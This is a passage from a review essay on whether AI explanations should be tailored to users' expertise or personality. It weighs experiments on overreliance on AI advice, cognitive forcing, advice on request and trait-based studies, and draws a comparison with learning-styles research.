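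This part of the argument has less support than the part about expertise. Expertise reversal has a well-developed explanation and many experiments behind it, although those experiments mostly test what people have learned, not how well they judge advice on a screen. Overload makes a trainee learn less, but an overloaded user of an AI system can simply follow its recommendations, and whether that hurts her depends on how often the AI is right.

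### From "people differ" to "tailor"

Suppose an AI system can give detailed or brief explanations. Half its users (group H) have a high need for cognition, and the other half (group L) have a low one. The table shows invented accuracy scores for two tasks.

| | Everyone gets detailed | Everyone gets brief | Each group gets its better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, group H | 80 | 70 | 80 |
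| First task, group L | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| First task, average | 72.5 | 65 | 72.5 |
| Second task, group H | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Second task, group L | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Second task, average | 70 | 68 | 73 |

In the first task, the trait predicts performance well. H beats L by 15 points with detailed explanations and by 10 with brief ones. But both groups do best with the detailed version, so a designer who gives it to everybody gains nothing by finding out who is in which group.

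A trait-by-support interaction is not always enough to justify tailoring. The first task has one, because detail adds ten points for H and only five for L, and a large experiment would find it statistically significant. Tailoring needs a crossover, as in the second task, where the better version for one group is the worse version for the other. The exception is when detail has a drawback, such as extra reading time. If that time is equivalent to losing seven points, H still gains three points from the detailed explanation in the first task and L loses two, so the designer should tailor.

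In the second task, perfect tailoring beats the best uniform design by three points. The whole gain comes from group L, which rises from 60 to 66, so the average would rise by only 0.6 points if one user in ten belonged to L.

Tailoring is also never perfect. An H user who gets the brief version by mistake loses ten points, and an L user who gets the detailed version loses six. If the system misclassifies a share e of each group, the average loss is 8e:

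average with tailoring = 73 − 8e

This falls to 70, the score of the uniform design, when e is 37.5%. Assigning the explanations by coin toss would score 69, which is worse than ignoring need for cognition and using the uniform design.

Systems that infer traits from behaviour can come close to that limit. Conati and colleagues report that one classifier identified need for cognition from people's eye movements with 67% accuracy, and needed data from most of the session to do so. In early results from a tutoring program, classifiers reached 68% accuracy for reading proficiency after 30 seconds of eye-tracking and 85% for conscientiousness after about two minutes of recorded actions. If errors were spread evenly over the two groups, 67% accuracy would leave 0.4 of the three points in the example, and 85% would leave 1.8.

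A cautious designer can keep the detailed version as the default and switch to the brief one only when the system is fairly sure that the user belongs to L. The brief version gains six points if she does and loses ten if she does not, so it is worth showing only when the probability that she belongs to L is above 10/16, or 62.5%. If the system's probabilities are accurate, this rule does no worse on average than always showing the detailed version, but many users still get the same explanation as before.

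Tailoring also has to be compared with the best uniform design available. Suppose a third version opens with a brief explanation that people can expand, and that H scores 79 with it and L scores 65. It averages 72 without any profiling, which beats tailoring if the system misclassifies more than one user in eight. But this version depends on people knowing when they need more detail, and those who least like to think hard may be the least likely to expand the explanation.

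### What tailoring requires

Tailoring therefore helps only if different groups do best with different support and the system can tell the groups apart. The characteristic that distinguishes them must also be stable. Expertise is a difficult case because beginners gain it as they learn. A system that tests a nurse's knowledge only in her first week may still be explaining the basics to her a year later. Miller concludes from research on learning that people should need fewer explanations as they get used to a system, and that an explanation shown unprompted with every decision may become a distraction.

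Finally, the benefit must outweigh the drawbacks. Users may have to fill in a questionnaire or let software track their behaviour. The developer has to build two versions and test how each affects people, including when the AI is wrong. Two colleagues discussing a case may find that the system gave them different reasons for the same advice. A three-point gain in accuracy might justify this in a hospital but not in a music app.

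By these standards, role is the easiest characteristic to use. An employer knows who is a nurse and who is a developer, roles rarely change, and the two groups often need such different information that a crossover is likely. The evidence for a crossover is strongest for task knowledge, which a short test can measure, but the designer has to keep measuring it. Personality is stable for years and a questionnaire can measure it reasonably well, but it is doubtful whether personality changes which explanation works best, and only experiments can settle that.

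### The precedent of learning styles

Educators have also tried to fit teaching to the individual. Many teachers came to believe that each student has a learning style, such as visual or verbal, and learns best when taught in that style. By 2004, Frank Coffield and colleagues had catalogued 71 models of learning styles.

Harold Pashler and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out what would count as evidence for the theory that teaching works better when it matches a student's learning style. Researchers must sort students by style, randomly assign the students in each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The best method for one group must then differ from the best method for another. Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that students have preferences and differ in ability, but very few studies with the right design, and several of those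 contradicted the theory. When Beth Rogowsky and colleagues (2015) compared adults who preferred listening with adults who preferred reading, neither group understood a book better in its preferred format.

The findings are not quite unanimous. A meta-analysis by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger (2024) found a small average benefit from matching, but only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the crossover that the theory predicts. This is weak support for a practice that requires schools to classify every student.

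Research on AI explanations could repeat the mistake. Asking users which explanation they like is easier than finding out which one helps them catch errors, and a preference for one style predicts accuracy as poorly here as it did in the classroom. Researchers also have many traits to choose from, and a tutoring study that Conati and colleagues summarise measured 11. A researcher who tests 11 traits against four outcomes at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two significant interactions by chance, unless she corrects for the number of tests.

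The analogy is weak in other ways. Learning styles are usually based on what students say they prefer, whereas a test can measure what a user knows. Expertise reversal is also the kind of crossover that Pashler and colleagues asked for. Learning-style theories mostly varied the format of a lesson, and the material often determines the best format for everyone, as when a geometry class needs diagrams. AI support can also vary in how much help it gives and whether the user must think first, and it is more plausible that people who dislike effort would respond differently to those changes. Software can also assign support at random and record the accuracy of every decision, so researchers can test for a crossover far more easily than schools could. The precedent applies most to personality traits, which, like learning styles, are easy to measure with a questionnaire and easy to believe in before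 anyone has run the experiment.

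## Experiments that gave everyone the same explanation

In most experiments on AI explanations, researchers give everyone in a group the same kind of explanation and compare the group's average with that of people who saw only the AI's answer or had no help. The results show how well one explanation can work for everybody, which is the baseline for judging tailored explanations. Because the researchers don't separate participants by type, these experiments cannot show whether different people need different support.

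### Explanations that raised agreement

By 2020, many researchers had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the studies they tabulated, the AI alone did better than people with its support. In one study, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time on their own and 75% with AI support, while the AI alone did so 87% of the time. Under those conditions, any design that gets people to agree with the AI more often will raise their scores.

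They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as good as its users. Some people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test (the data that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed), with an AI that was right on 65%. People who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions.

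On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they got 89%, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they got 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

This flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that those mistakes were so obvious to most readers that people learned to discount the AI.

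To fix this, they also highlighted the evidence for the second most likely answer, in one version always and in another only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less on doubtful cases, but their accuracy did not improve, because someone who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer. On the beer reviews, people who saw explanations by an expert were about as accurate as those who saw only a confidence score, although more of them rated the AI's help as useful (70% compared with 57%).

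The baseline included a confidence score, which already warns people where the AI is likely to fail. The experiments therefore show that explanations added nothing to that warning, but they don't show whether explanations would improve on an answer shown alone. Still, few people seem to have used explanations as designers hope. In a sample of written comments, 42% of people who had seen explanations mentioned using them, and only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

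### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs meant to make people stop and think instead of skimming an AI's explanations, using 199 online workers. Each worker saw photos of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one with few carbohydrates and a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the photos. In the ordinary designs, its suggestions and reasons appeared immediately. The three cognitive forcing designs made people click to see the advice, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

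| Correct answers | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Whole swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people given ordinary explanations picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without any AI. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that loss, but it did not raise accuracy over all questions. The AI's advice was correct on three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those by about five points (from roughly 72% to 67% for the ingredient to remove), as people also became more sceptical of good advice.

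Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants by need for cognition and concluded that forcing mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct swaps from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, and only the first rise was statistically significant. But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to remove, going from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The researchers compared designs within each group but did not test whether one group gained more than the other. A significant rise in only one group does not establish that difference. Neither group did better with ordinary explanations than with forcing on these questions.

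When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so users who are allowed to choose may pick a design that helps them less. The high group, which arguably gained the most, trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89 out of five) and liked them less. The low group rated both kinds about the same.

Gajos and Mamykina took the idea further in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). They treated learning as a sign of engagement, because people who think about an explanation should learn something from it. In three experiments, people made nutrition decisions with a simulated AI. When they saw a recommendation and an explanation together, they decided better than they did without help but learned nothing. The same happened when they answered first and then saw both. When they saw only the explanation and had to reach the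 answer themselves, they decided better and also learned. The result for people who answered first casts some doubt on cognitive forcing, since it suggests that a forced first answer may not make people study the explanation that follows.

### Two accounts of why people accept bad advice

Psychologists often distinguish fast, habitual judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues used this distinction to explain overreliance on AI. In their account, evaluating each explanation, as designers assume people do, takes effort, so people act on a general impression of the AI's competence instead. An explanation then makes the AI seem competent whatever its content. This implies that designers should change how people interact with the advice, because improving the explanations does little for people who don't read them.

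Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed another account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. Many explanations are nearly as hard to check as the problem is to solve, so accepting the AI's answer is a reasonable choice for someone in a hurry. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay for a correct answer all affected overreliance. Explanations could reduce it when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided.

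Both accounts predict that many people will skip an explanation that takes work, but they differ on what would change this. If people skip explanations out of habit, easier explanations should make little difference, but if they are weighing the effort against the benefit, easier explanations and higher stakes should both help. The maze studies favour the second account, as does the exception in the book reviews, where people caught easily visible errors even though nothing in the design slowed them down.

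The forcing experiment is weaker evidence for the engagement account than it looks. Buçinca and colleagues designed it around that account, and it reduced overreliance without any change to the explanations. But a person who has to wait 30 seconds can't save that time by accepting the AI's answer immediately, and a person who has already given an answer has done part of the checking. Both designs therefore change how much extra time or effort thinking takes, as well as people's habit of not doing it. The learning result also fits either account, because without a recommendation to copy, people can't get the answer with less effort by ignoring the explanation.

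Even people who engage with explanations can accept wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people, most with considerable experience of machine learning, to predict incomes from personal data and occupations from short biographies. They had to think aloud, which probably made them more attentive than usual. Explanations based on features still led them to accept wrong predictions, while two similar past cases with their true outcomes reduced overreliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone. Overriding the AI required knowledge that people couldn't gain on the spot by trying harder. They did it when they had a strong hunch about the answer, thought the AI had weighed a feature wrongly, or recognised a kind of case it was likely to get wrong.

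In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI support did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people choose between options. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. The experiments varied widely, so some explanations may still help on some tasks, but adding an explanation is unlikely to be a dependable way to improve decisions.

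### Evidence without a recommendation

One response is to stop recommending answers. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed "evaluative AI", where a system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the conclusion to the user. Someone who thinks running might suit Daniel could ask about it and learn that it would help him lose weight but do little for his flexibility. She could then ask the same about pilates. Miller argued that people naturally start with a few possibilities and test them, whereas a recommendation leaves them only to accept or reject it. He expected evaluative AI to reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

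This was a position paper without an experiment. Gajos and Mamykina's result gives its proposal some indirect support, but their participants saw reasons for one answer, which nearly reveals the answer. Participants in the beer-review experiment saw evidence for two answers, but they also saw a recommendation, so that experiment didn't test the proposal either. If the AI is much more accurate than the user, hiding its answer may lower her accuracy. Reading the evidence for every option also takes time.

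Later work has tested the part about evidence, though with the recommendation still on the screen. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the fact-checking experiment described earlier. Two groups saw the two kinds of explanation, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims, four of which the AI had got wrong, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They could open two documents that the AI had used with one click, on the same screen.

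People used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. About two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that gave links to outside sources, 7% to 28% of people clicked. People without an explanation were the most likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other groups), so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading.

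People checked when checking was easy, which fits the view that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents reduced overreliance, and the earlier studies with low click rates used other tasks. Deciding to do more research is also easier than finding the right answer, and someone who always chose it would avoid overreliance without ever settling a claim. The researchers had removed the names of the sources from the documents, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

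In pilot sessions for this study, Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true, and found that they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit of five minutes per claim to draw attention back to the AI's verdict. How much people rely on an AI in an experiment depends partly on design choices such as the wording of the question and the time allowed.

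### Advice on request

Another way to keep people thinking is to hold back the advice until they want it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried this on a task like a passport check, where people decide whether two photos show the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. Under Schoeffer and colleagues' rule, a person has to follow more than 85% of such an AI's verdicts to outperform it, so they can reject only a few correct ones.

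In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict only if they asked for it. They asked in 27% of cases and then usually accepted the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but made more of their own. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict always appeared.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a similarity rating, a percentage for how alike the two faces were. They asked in only 13% of cases, and more often when the verdict was wrong (20%) than when it was right (12%). After asking, they agreed with the AI less. This made them less accurate when it was right, and any benefit when it was wrong was too small to be statistically reliable. Because people chose when to see the rating, and probably asked for it when they already had doubts, the experiment cannot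 separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the doubt.

A third experiment gave its 86 participants no such choice. They answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They scored 93.2%, slightly above the AI but not significantly better than when the verdict always appeared. They gave in to wrong advice less often, but when they made the same mistake as the AI, nothing prompted them to look again. Only three pairs in each block of 40 had a wrong verdict, so Kokje and colleagues had limited power to detect changes in overreliance.

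These experiments help show whether letting people ask for advice is enough. The nutrition study left that open because Buçinca and colleagues reported their three forcing designs together and found no significant differences between them. Letting people ask wasn't enough in the face task, at least for accuracy. People seem to ask for a verdict when they are unsure, and being unsure makes it hard to reject the verdict they get.

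### Language-model explanations and the task

Bansal tested the law-school questions with short arguments that a person had written or condensed, and got a null result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used explanations from ChatGPT-5 for similar questions, and compared these questions with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern.

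Explanations did not improve accuracy on the puzzles. In a study with 27 students, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second study, 100 students worked with no AI, with its answer alone, or with its answer plus a written explanation, a heatmap or a probability for each option. Accuracy was 25% with no AI and between 54% and 61% with AI, with no significant differences among the four kinds of support.

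The results were different for the law questions. Eighty students each answered ten questions, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right on six.

| Support on the law questions | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
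| With language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations followed more of its correct answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, and they scored higher than the AI's 60%. Designers hope for this pattern, but it is rare in this literature. The expert explanations, taken from Bansal's experiment, were at most two sentences long, so the language model's explanations may simply have given students more reasoning to inspect. The effort needed to check an explanation may explain the contrast between tasks. A reader can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but has to translate it into shapes before testing it against a visual puzzle.

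The finding needs a larger replication. Each group had 20 students, and the researchers made no calculation beforehand of how many they needed. Cohen and colleagues also changed the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities along with the task, so the task may not be the cause. On the law questions, for instance, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which made the probabilities a poor warning. (The paper also gives an identical test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, probably a copying slip.)

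Longer explanations can also mislead. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes experiments in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) varied the style of language-model explanations for 301 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the engagement account, since people apparently took length as a sign of quality. It is also compatible with the law-school result, because extra text can add reasoning that a reader can test or just add words. Koch also cites work by Moritz von Zahn and colleagues (2025) in which explanations improved people's judgement of when to hand a task to the AI, provided they could see how its reasoning differed from their own, an idea that contrastive explanations build on.

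### What averages and short tasks leave out

The flat averages in these experiments could hide users like A and B. Participants in Bansal's experiments did behave differently from one another. In the coded comments, 22% said they mostly ignored the AI, and another 25% said they made their own decision and then used the AI to check it.

But such differences need not come from stable traits. The share of participants who mostly ignored the AI was 11% on the law questions, 23% on the beer reviews and 30% on the book reviews, where its advice added least to what people already knew. Some participants said they changed their approach after they or the AI made a few mistakes. Sorting these people by personality could miss most of what made them differ. Experiments that give everyone the same explanation rarely measure enough about their participants to show where the differences come from, and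 few are large enough to compare subgroups reliably.

The experiments may also produce some of the overreliance they measure. Zhang, Tong and colleagues noted in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that participants typically make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, which is tiring and unlike many real jobs. They had 47 people match 50 short biographies to occupations with help from an AI that made one wrong prediction in every block of five. As the series went on, people generally spent less time on each biography and accepted more wrong predictions. For people who finished in one sitting, the fitted rate of overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last.

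To test whether tiredness was the cause, half the participants did one block at a time, with breaks of at least an hour. Overall, they relied on wrong predictions no less than the other participants did, although overreliance fell slightly over time among those who saw no explanations. The test was weak because the sample was small and people complained about having so many sessions. Zhang and colleagues could not say whether participants got tired or came to trust the AI more with experience. Growing trust would be the worse problem for designers, since it would also occur at work.

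The error rates were also artificially high, so that researchers could observe enough mistakes. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals and on 40% of the law questions that Cohen and colleagues used. People who see an error only once a week may watch for it less carefully. Bansal's participants also learned after every question whether they had been right, whereas many professionals wait months for such feedback or never get it.

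A half-hour session also cannot show what happens to skill. In a longer study that Koch summarises, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed 994 students who practised mathematics over a school term, some with AI tutors based on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on later tests without it. A version that made students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers largely avoided this harm. The students were trying to learn rather than checking advice, so the figures do not carry over directly to decisions at work. But the study does show that help can improve performance in the session that researchers measure and still leave people worse off afterwards.

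Most of the participants were online workers or students, with little at stake beyond a small payment. Kokje and colleagues caution that people who check faces every day may treat the AI's advice differently. Clinicians may too, because their training makes them better able to challenge a wrong recommendation, though they have less time to do so at work.

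## Studies that test whether a user's traits predict the response to explanations

Researchers measure traits such as personality, usually with a questionnaire, and compare them with how people use or judge an explanation. Many studies can detect only a main effect, which means that people who score high on a trait do better or worse than others with the same explanation. Tailoring usually requires a crossover, where high scorers do better with one explanation and low scorers do better with another.

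### Where the idea came from

Much of this research began with recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, films or posts. Pigi Kouki and colleagues studied how people with different characteristics perceive different styles of explanation. *To Explain or not to Explain* (Millecamp, Htun and colleagues, 2019) tested whether some people benefit more than others from having explanations. Each of 71 online workers made two playlists of 15 songs with a recommender linked to their Spotify account. In one version, they could click a "Why?" button to compare a song's tempo, energy and other attributes with their stated preferences. The other version had no explanations.

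Explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need for cognition less confident. The direction of this crossover is unexpected, since people who enjoy thinking might seem to have more use for a chart. But confidence does not show whether a playlist was any good, and the researchers also measured six other characteristics. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that a 2020 follow-up found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived explanations. The explanations were always visible in the follow-up, so the trait may have mattered in the first study only because people had to choose to look.

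Later studies varied the explanation itself. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) built a system that recommended tweets to researchers based on their publications. It offered three levels of explanation: a basic one that marked the matching interest in colour and gave a similarity score, an intermediate one that compared the user's interests with the tweet's keywords in a heatmap, and an advanced one that showed the algorithm's steps. Thirty-one people rated each level on seven qualities, including trust and satisfaction.

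Six personal characteristics and seven ratings gave 42 possible interactions, of which six were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.030 and 0.048. If no characteristic mattered, about two of the 42 should be significant by chance. Six is more than that, but ratings by the same people tend to be correlated, so chance findings can cluster. Three of the six involved openness to new technology. The strictest common correction for 42 tests would require a p-value below 0.0012, and none of the six was close to that.

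People with a high need for cognition were least satisfied with the advanced explanation, the opposite of what the trait would predict. They also wrote 12 of the 15 critical comments about it. Some complained that the letters were too small to read, and others that the diagram was the same for every tweet. The comments suggest a simpler reason for this interaction, which is that these people may have noticed the flaws because they looked more closely. A better diagram would fix the problem for all users, and none of them would need to fill in a questionnaire.

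Few researchers in this field have collected the data needed to check such findings. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), Wardatzky and colleagues surveyed how studies of recommender explanations describe their participants. No characteristic appeared in every paper, and at most a tenth of the papers reported personality. The typical participant was an educated person in their twenties or thirties living in the United States, and samples this narrow make differences between users harder to find.

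### Many traits and one kind of explanation

The best-known sceptical study is by Nimmo and colleagues, who asked 149 people aged 18 to 67 to imagine working for a social media company that had just installed software to flag toxic comments. Each person had 20 minutes to review as many of 100 comments as they could. The screen highlighted the ten words in each comment that LIME rated most important and showed their weights in a bar chart. In one comment about political correctness, a swear word had a weight of 0.83 and no other word had more than 0.03. People could correct the software's label, change a word's weight or add words it had missed.

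Before the task, participants rated their experience with AI and filled in a short personality questionnaire with two items for each of the Big Five traits. The researchers logged how participants engaged with the system. Afterwards, they asked participants how much they trusted the system and how well they thought they understood it, and tested their actual understanding with 12 questions worth 15 points in total.

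Age, gender, experience and personality had no significant relation to engagement, and the models for trust were not significant either. Age was weakly related to how well people thought they understood the system. Only age and openness predicted how well they actually understood it. Scores for actual understanding were about half a point lower for each extra ten years of age, and for each extra point on the seven-point openness scale. Age and the five personality traits together explained about 11% of the variation in these scores.

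Even these two results are uncertain. Nimmo and colleagues point out that the short questionnaire is less reliable for openness than for the other traits, and suspect it may have measured something else. The test of understanding also included questions about the interface, such as how to adjust a word's weight. Older people may therefore have scored lower because the software was unfamiliar, even if they understood the highlighted words.

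The sample was large enough to detect moderate effects. Nimmo and colleagues had calculated that they needed 117 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, and with 149 they could detect one of 0.15. If these figures refer to Cohen's f², the usual measure for this kind of analysis, an effect size of 0.15 means the characteristics together explain about 13% of the variation in an outcome. The study would probably have detected an influence of that size on trust or engagement, but could easily have missed one that explained only 3% or 4%.

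This is good evidence that personality is a poor predictor of how well lay people do with highlighted words. It is weak evidence against tailoring, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. Suppose that open and less open people both average 70 points with highlighted words, but that with example cases the first group averages 80 and the second 60. An experiment that used only highlighted words would find no effect of openness, yet it would be worthwhile to show example cases to open people and highlighted words to the others. Older people scored lower, but they might have done so with any explanation, in which case tailoring to age would not help. Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not cover other types of explanation. They suggest that designers should first consider larger groups, such as data scientists and subject experts. That may be good advice, but their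 experiment did not test it, since they recruited people without regard to such roles.

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, tried to improve on the measurements. They used the 44-item personality questionnaire and tested people's knowledge of machine learning with ten questions. They admitted only people who got at least half right, and also ended up with 149 participants. Participants guessed whether each of eight people in 1994 census data had earned more than $50,000 a year, first on their own and then again with the AI's prediction and a SHAP chart. The researchers chose ambiguous cases, and the AI was right on only four of the eight. They wanted to learn about high-stakes decisions but acknowledge that nothing was at stake in this task.

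Khadar and colleagues first assumed linear effects, as most earlier researchers had, and found that neither personality nor experience on its own significantly predicted changes in people's answers, confidence or trust, or how often they relied on the AI inappropriately. They then tried models that allowed for nonlinear effects and combinations of characteristics. In these models, people who knew more about machine learning relied on the AI inappropriately less often. Conscientiousness predicted changes in confidence, and neuroticism combined with hours of experience predicted changes in trust.

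The last result is an interaction between a trait and experience. It does not show that anyone needed a different explanation, because everyone saw the same kind of chart. Nobody saw the prediction without a chart, so people may have been reacting to the prediction alone. Flexible models can also fit noise, and the one for trust accounted for 40% of the variation but only 26% after an adjustment for its complexity. Khadar and colleagues find the result intuitive, but their explanation allows neuroticism to make trust better or worse, so almost any pattern would have fitted it. They present these analyses as exploratory, and other researchers would need to repeat them on new data.

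In both studies, experience predicted responses to explanations more often than personality or demographics did. This is consistent with the theoretical case for tailoring explanations to users' knowledge, but neither study measured knowledge of the task itself, which varies much more among professionals such as clinicians.

### Studies that varied the explanation

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, varied the tone of explanations while keeping the content the same. In one experiment, 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch invented films. In another, 338 people gave their views on controversial questions, such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. In a third, 215 people estimated the risk that a defendant would commit another crime. Participants answered the same questions three times, first without an explanation, then with a neutral one,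 and finally with one in a randomly chosen tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. A control group saw the neutral version again the third time.

Age did interact with tone in the film experiment. Interest in the films tended to rise with age when the tone was formal (a correlation of 0.31) and to fall with age when it was romantic (−0.31). Both correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Gender also interacted with tone in the film and defendant experiments, but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between particular groups. No correlation with personality was significant after correction in any of the experiments. Okoso and colleagues still suggest why agreeable people, for instance, might be more receptive to humorous advice, which gives chance patterns more weight than they deserve.

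The tone study therefore has the right design, but its outcomes do not show whether tailoring improves decisions. One outcome was how much people wanted to watch a film, which has no correct answer. For the defendants, the researchers measured how far people's estimates moved, but not whether they became more accurate. A designer who gave older people the formal version might only be persuading them more effectively. In the experiment on controversial questions, the humorous tone reduced people's agreement with the AI's argument whatever their age, gender or personality, so a designer who wants people to take an argument seriously can leave out the jokes for everyone.

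Cau and Spano compared four kinds of explanation by asking 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no help, one saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy, and four groups also saw one kind of explanation: similar past applications, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule, or changes to the application that would have reversed the prediction. The researchers also divided participants at the median score on six questions about need for cognition.

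Among people who saw explanations, those with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than those with a low one (p = 0.78) and did not find the task easier (p = 0.47). The accuracy estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about six percentage points. When asked what had mattered most to their decisions, both groups ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction and confidence last.

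The AI's apparent confidence made far more difference. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people agreed with the AI. In one case where the AI was confident and wrong, 85% of people followed it. A designer could therefore reduce overreliance more here by correcting misleading confidence scores than by sorting users by personality.

The study could also have shown whether the best explanation differed between the two groups, but Cau and Spano report only a comparison of the groups' averages. About 48 users received each kind of explanation, roughly 24 from each group, so the experiment could have detected such a difference only if it was large.

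### The record of need for cognition

Need for cognition has a better theoretical case than the Big Five, because it concerns willingness to do the work of checking an AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer the most direct support. Fifty undergraduates solved 14 programming problems with suggestions from a chatbot, six of which contained deliberate errors. Students with a higher need for cognition more often relied on the chatbot appropriately (a correlation of 0.37).

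However, need for cognition had no significant correlation with accepting wrong suggestions, although most theories predict one. High scorers did better because they rejected fewer correct suggestions (a correlation of −0.31). Students who rated their own programming knowledge highly showed the same pattern, with a stronger correlation for rejecting correct suggestions (−0.44). The need-for-cognition questions were also specific to programming, such as whether students liked to understand how code works, so they may have measured interest or skill in programming as much as a general enjoyment of thinking. With only 50 students, a correlation had to be at least about 0.28 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a modest link with overreliance.

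The table lists this result with earlier ones. The 2020 follow-up, the result on learning and the maze result come from Cau and Spano's review.

| Study | Outcome | Did need for cognition matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Millecamp and colleagues, music | Confidence in the playlist | Yes. Explanations raised it in the low group and lowered it in the high group |
| The 2020 follow-up, music | Perception of explanations | No |
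| Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, meals | Correct swaps when the AI was wrong | Unclear. Forcing had a significant benefit only in the high group, but nobody tested the difference |
| Gajos and Mamykina, nutrition | Learning | Yes. The high group learned more from explanations without recommendations |
| Chatti and colleagues, tweets | Satisfaction | Yes. The high group was least satisfied with the most detailed version |
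| Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | Overreliance | No |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Accuracy and difficulty | No |
| Pitts and colleagues, programming | Use of good and bad advice | Partly. High scorers rejected less good advice, but the trait did not predict accepting bad advice |

The three clear positive results concern confidence, satisfaction and learning. None of these studies shows clearly that people with a high need for cognition catch more of an AI's errors, or that they need a different explanation to do so. The learning result is the most promising for tailoring, because a designer who wants users to gain skill might withhold recommendations from people who will think through the explanation. Tailoring would still need a crossover, in which each group does better with a different kind of support. Software that learns how to support each group separately can test for this more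 directly.

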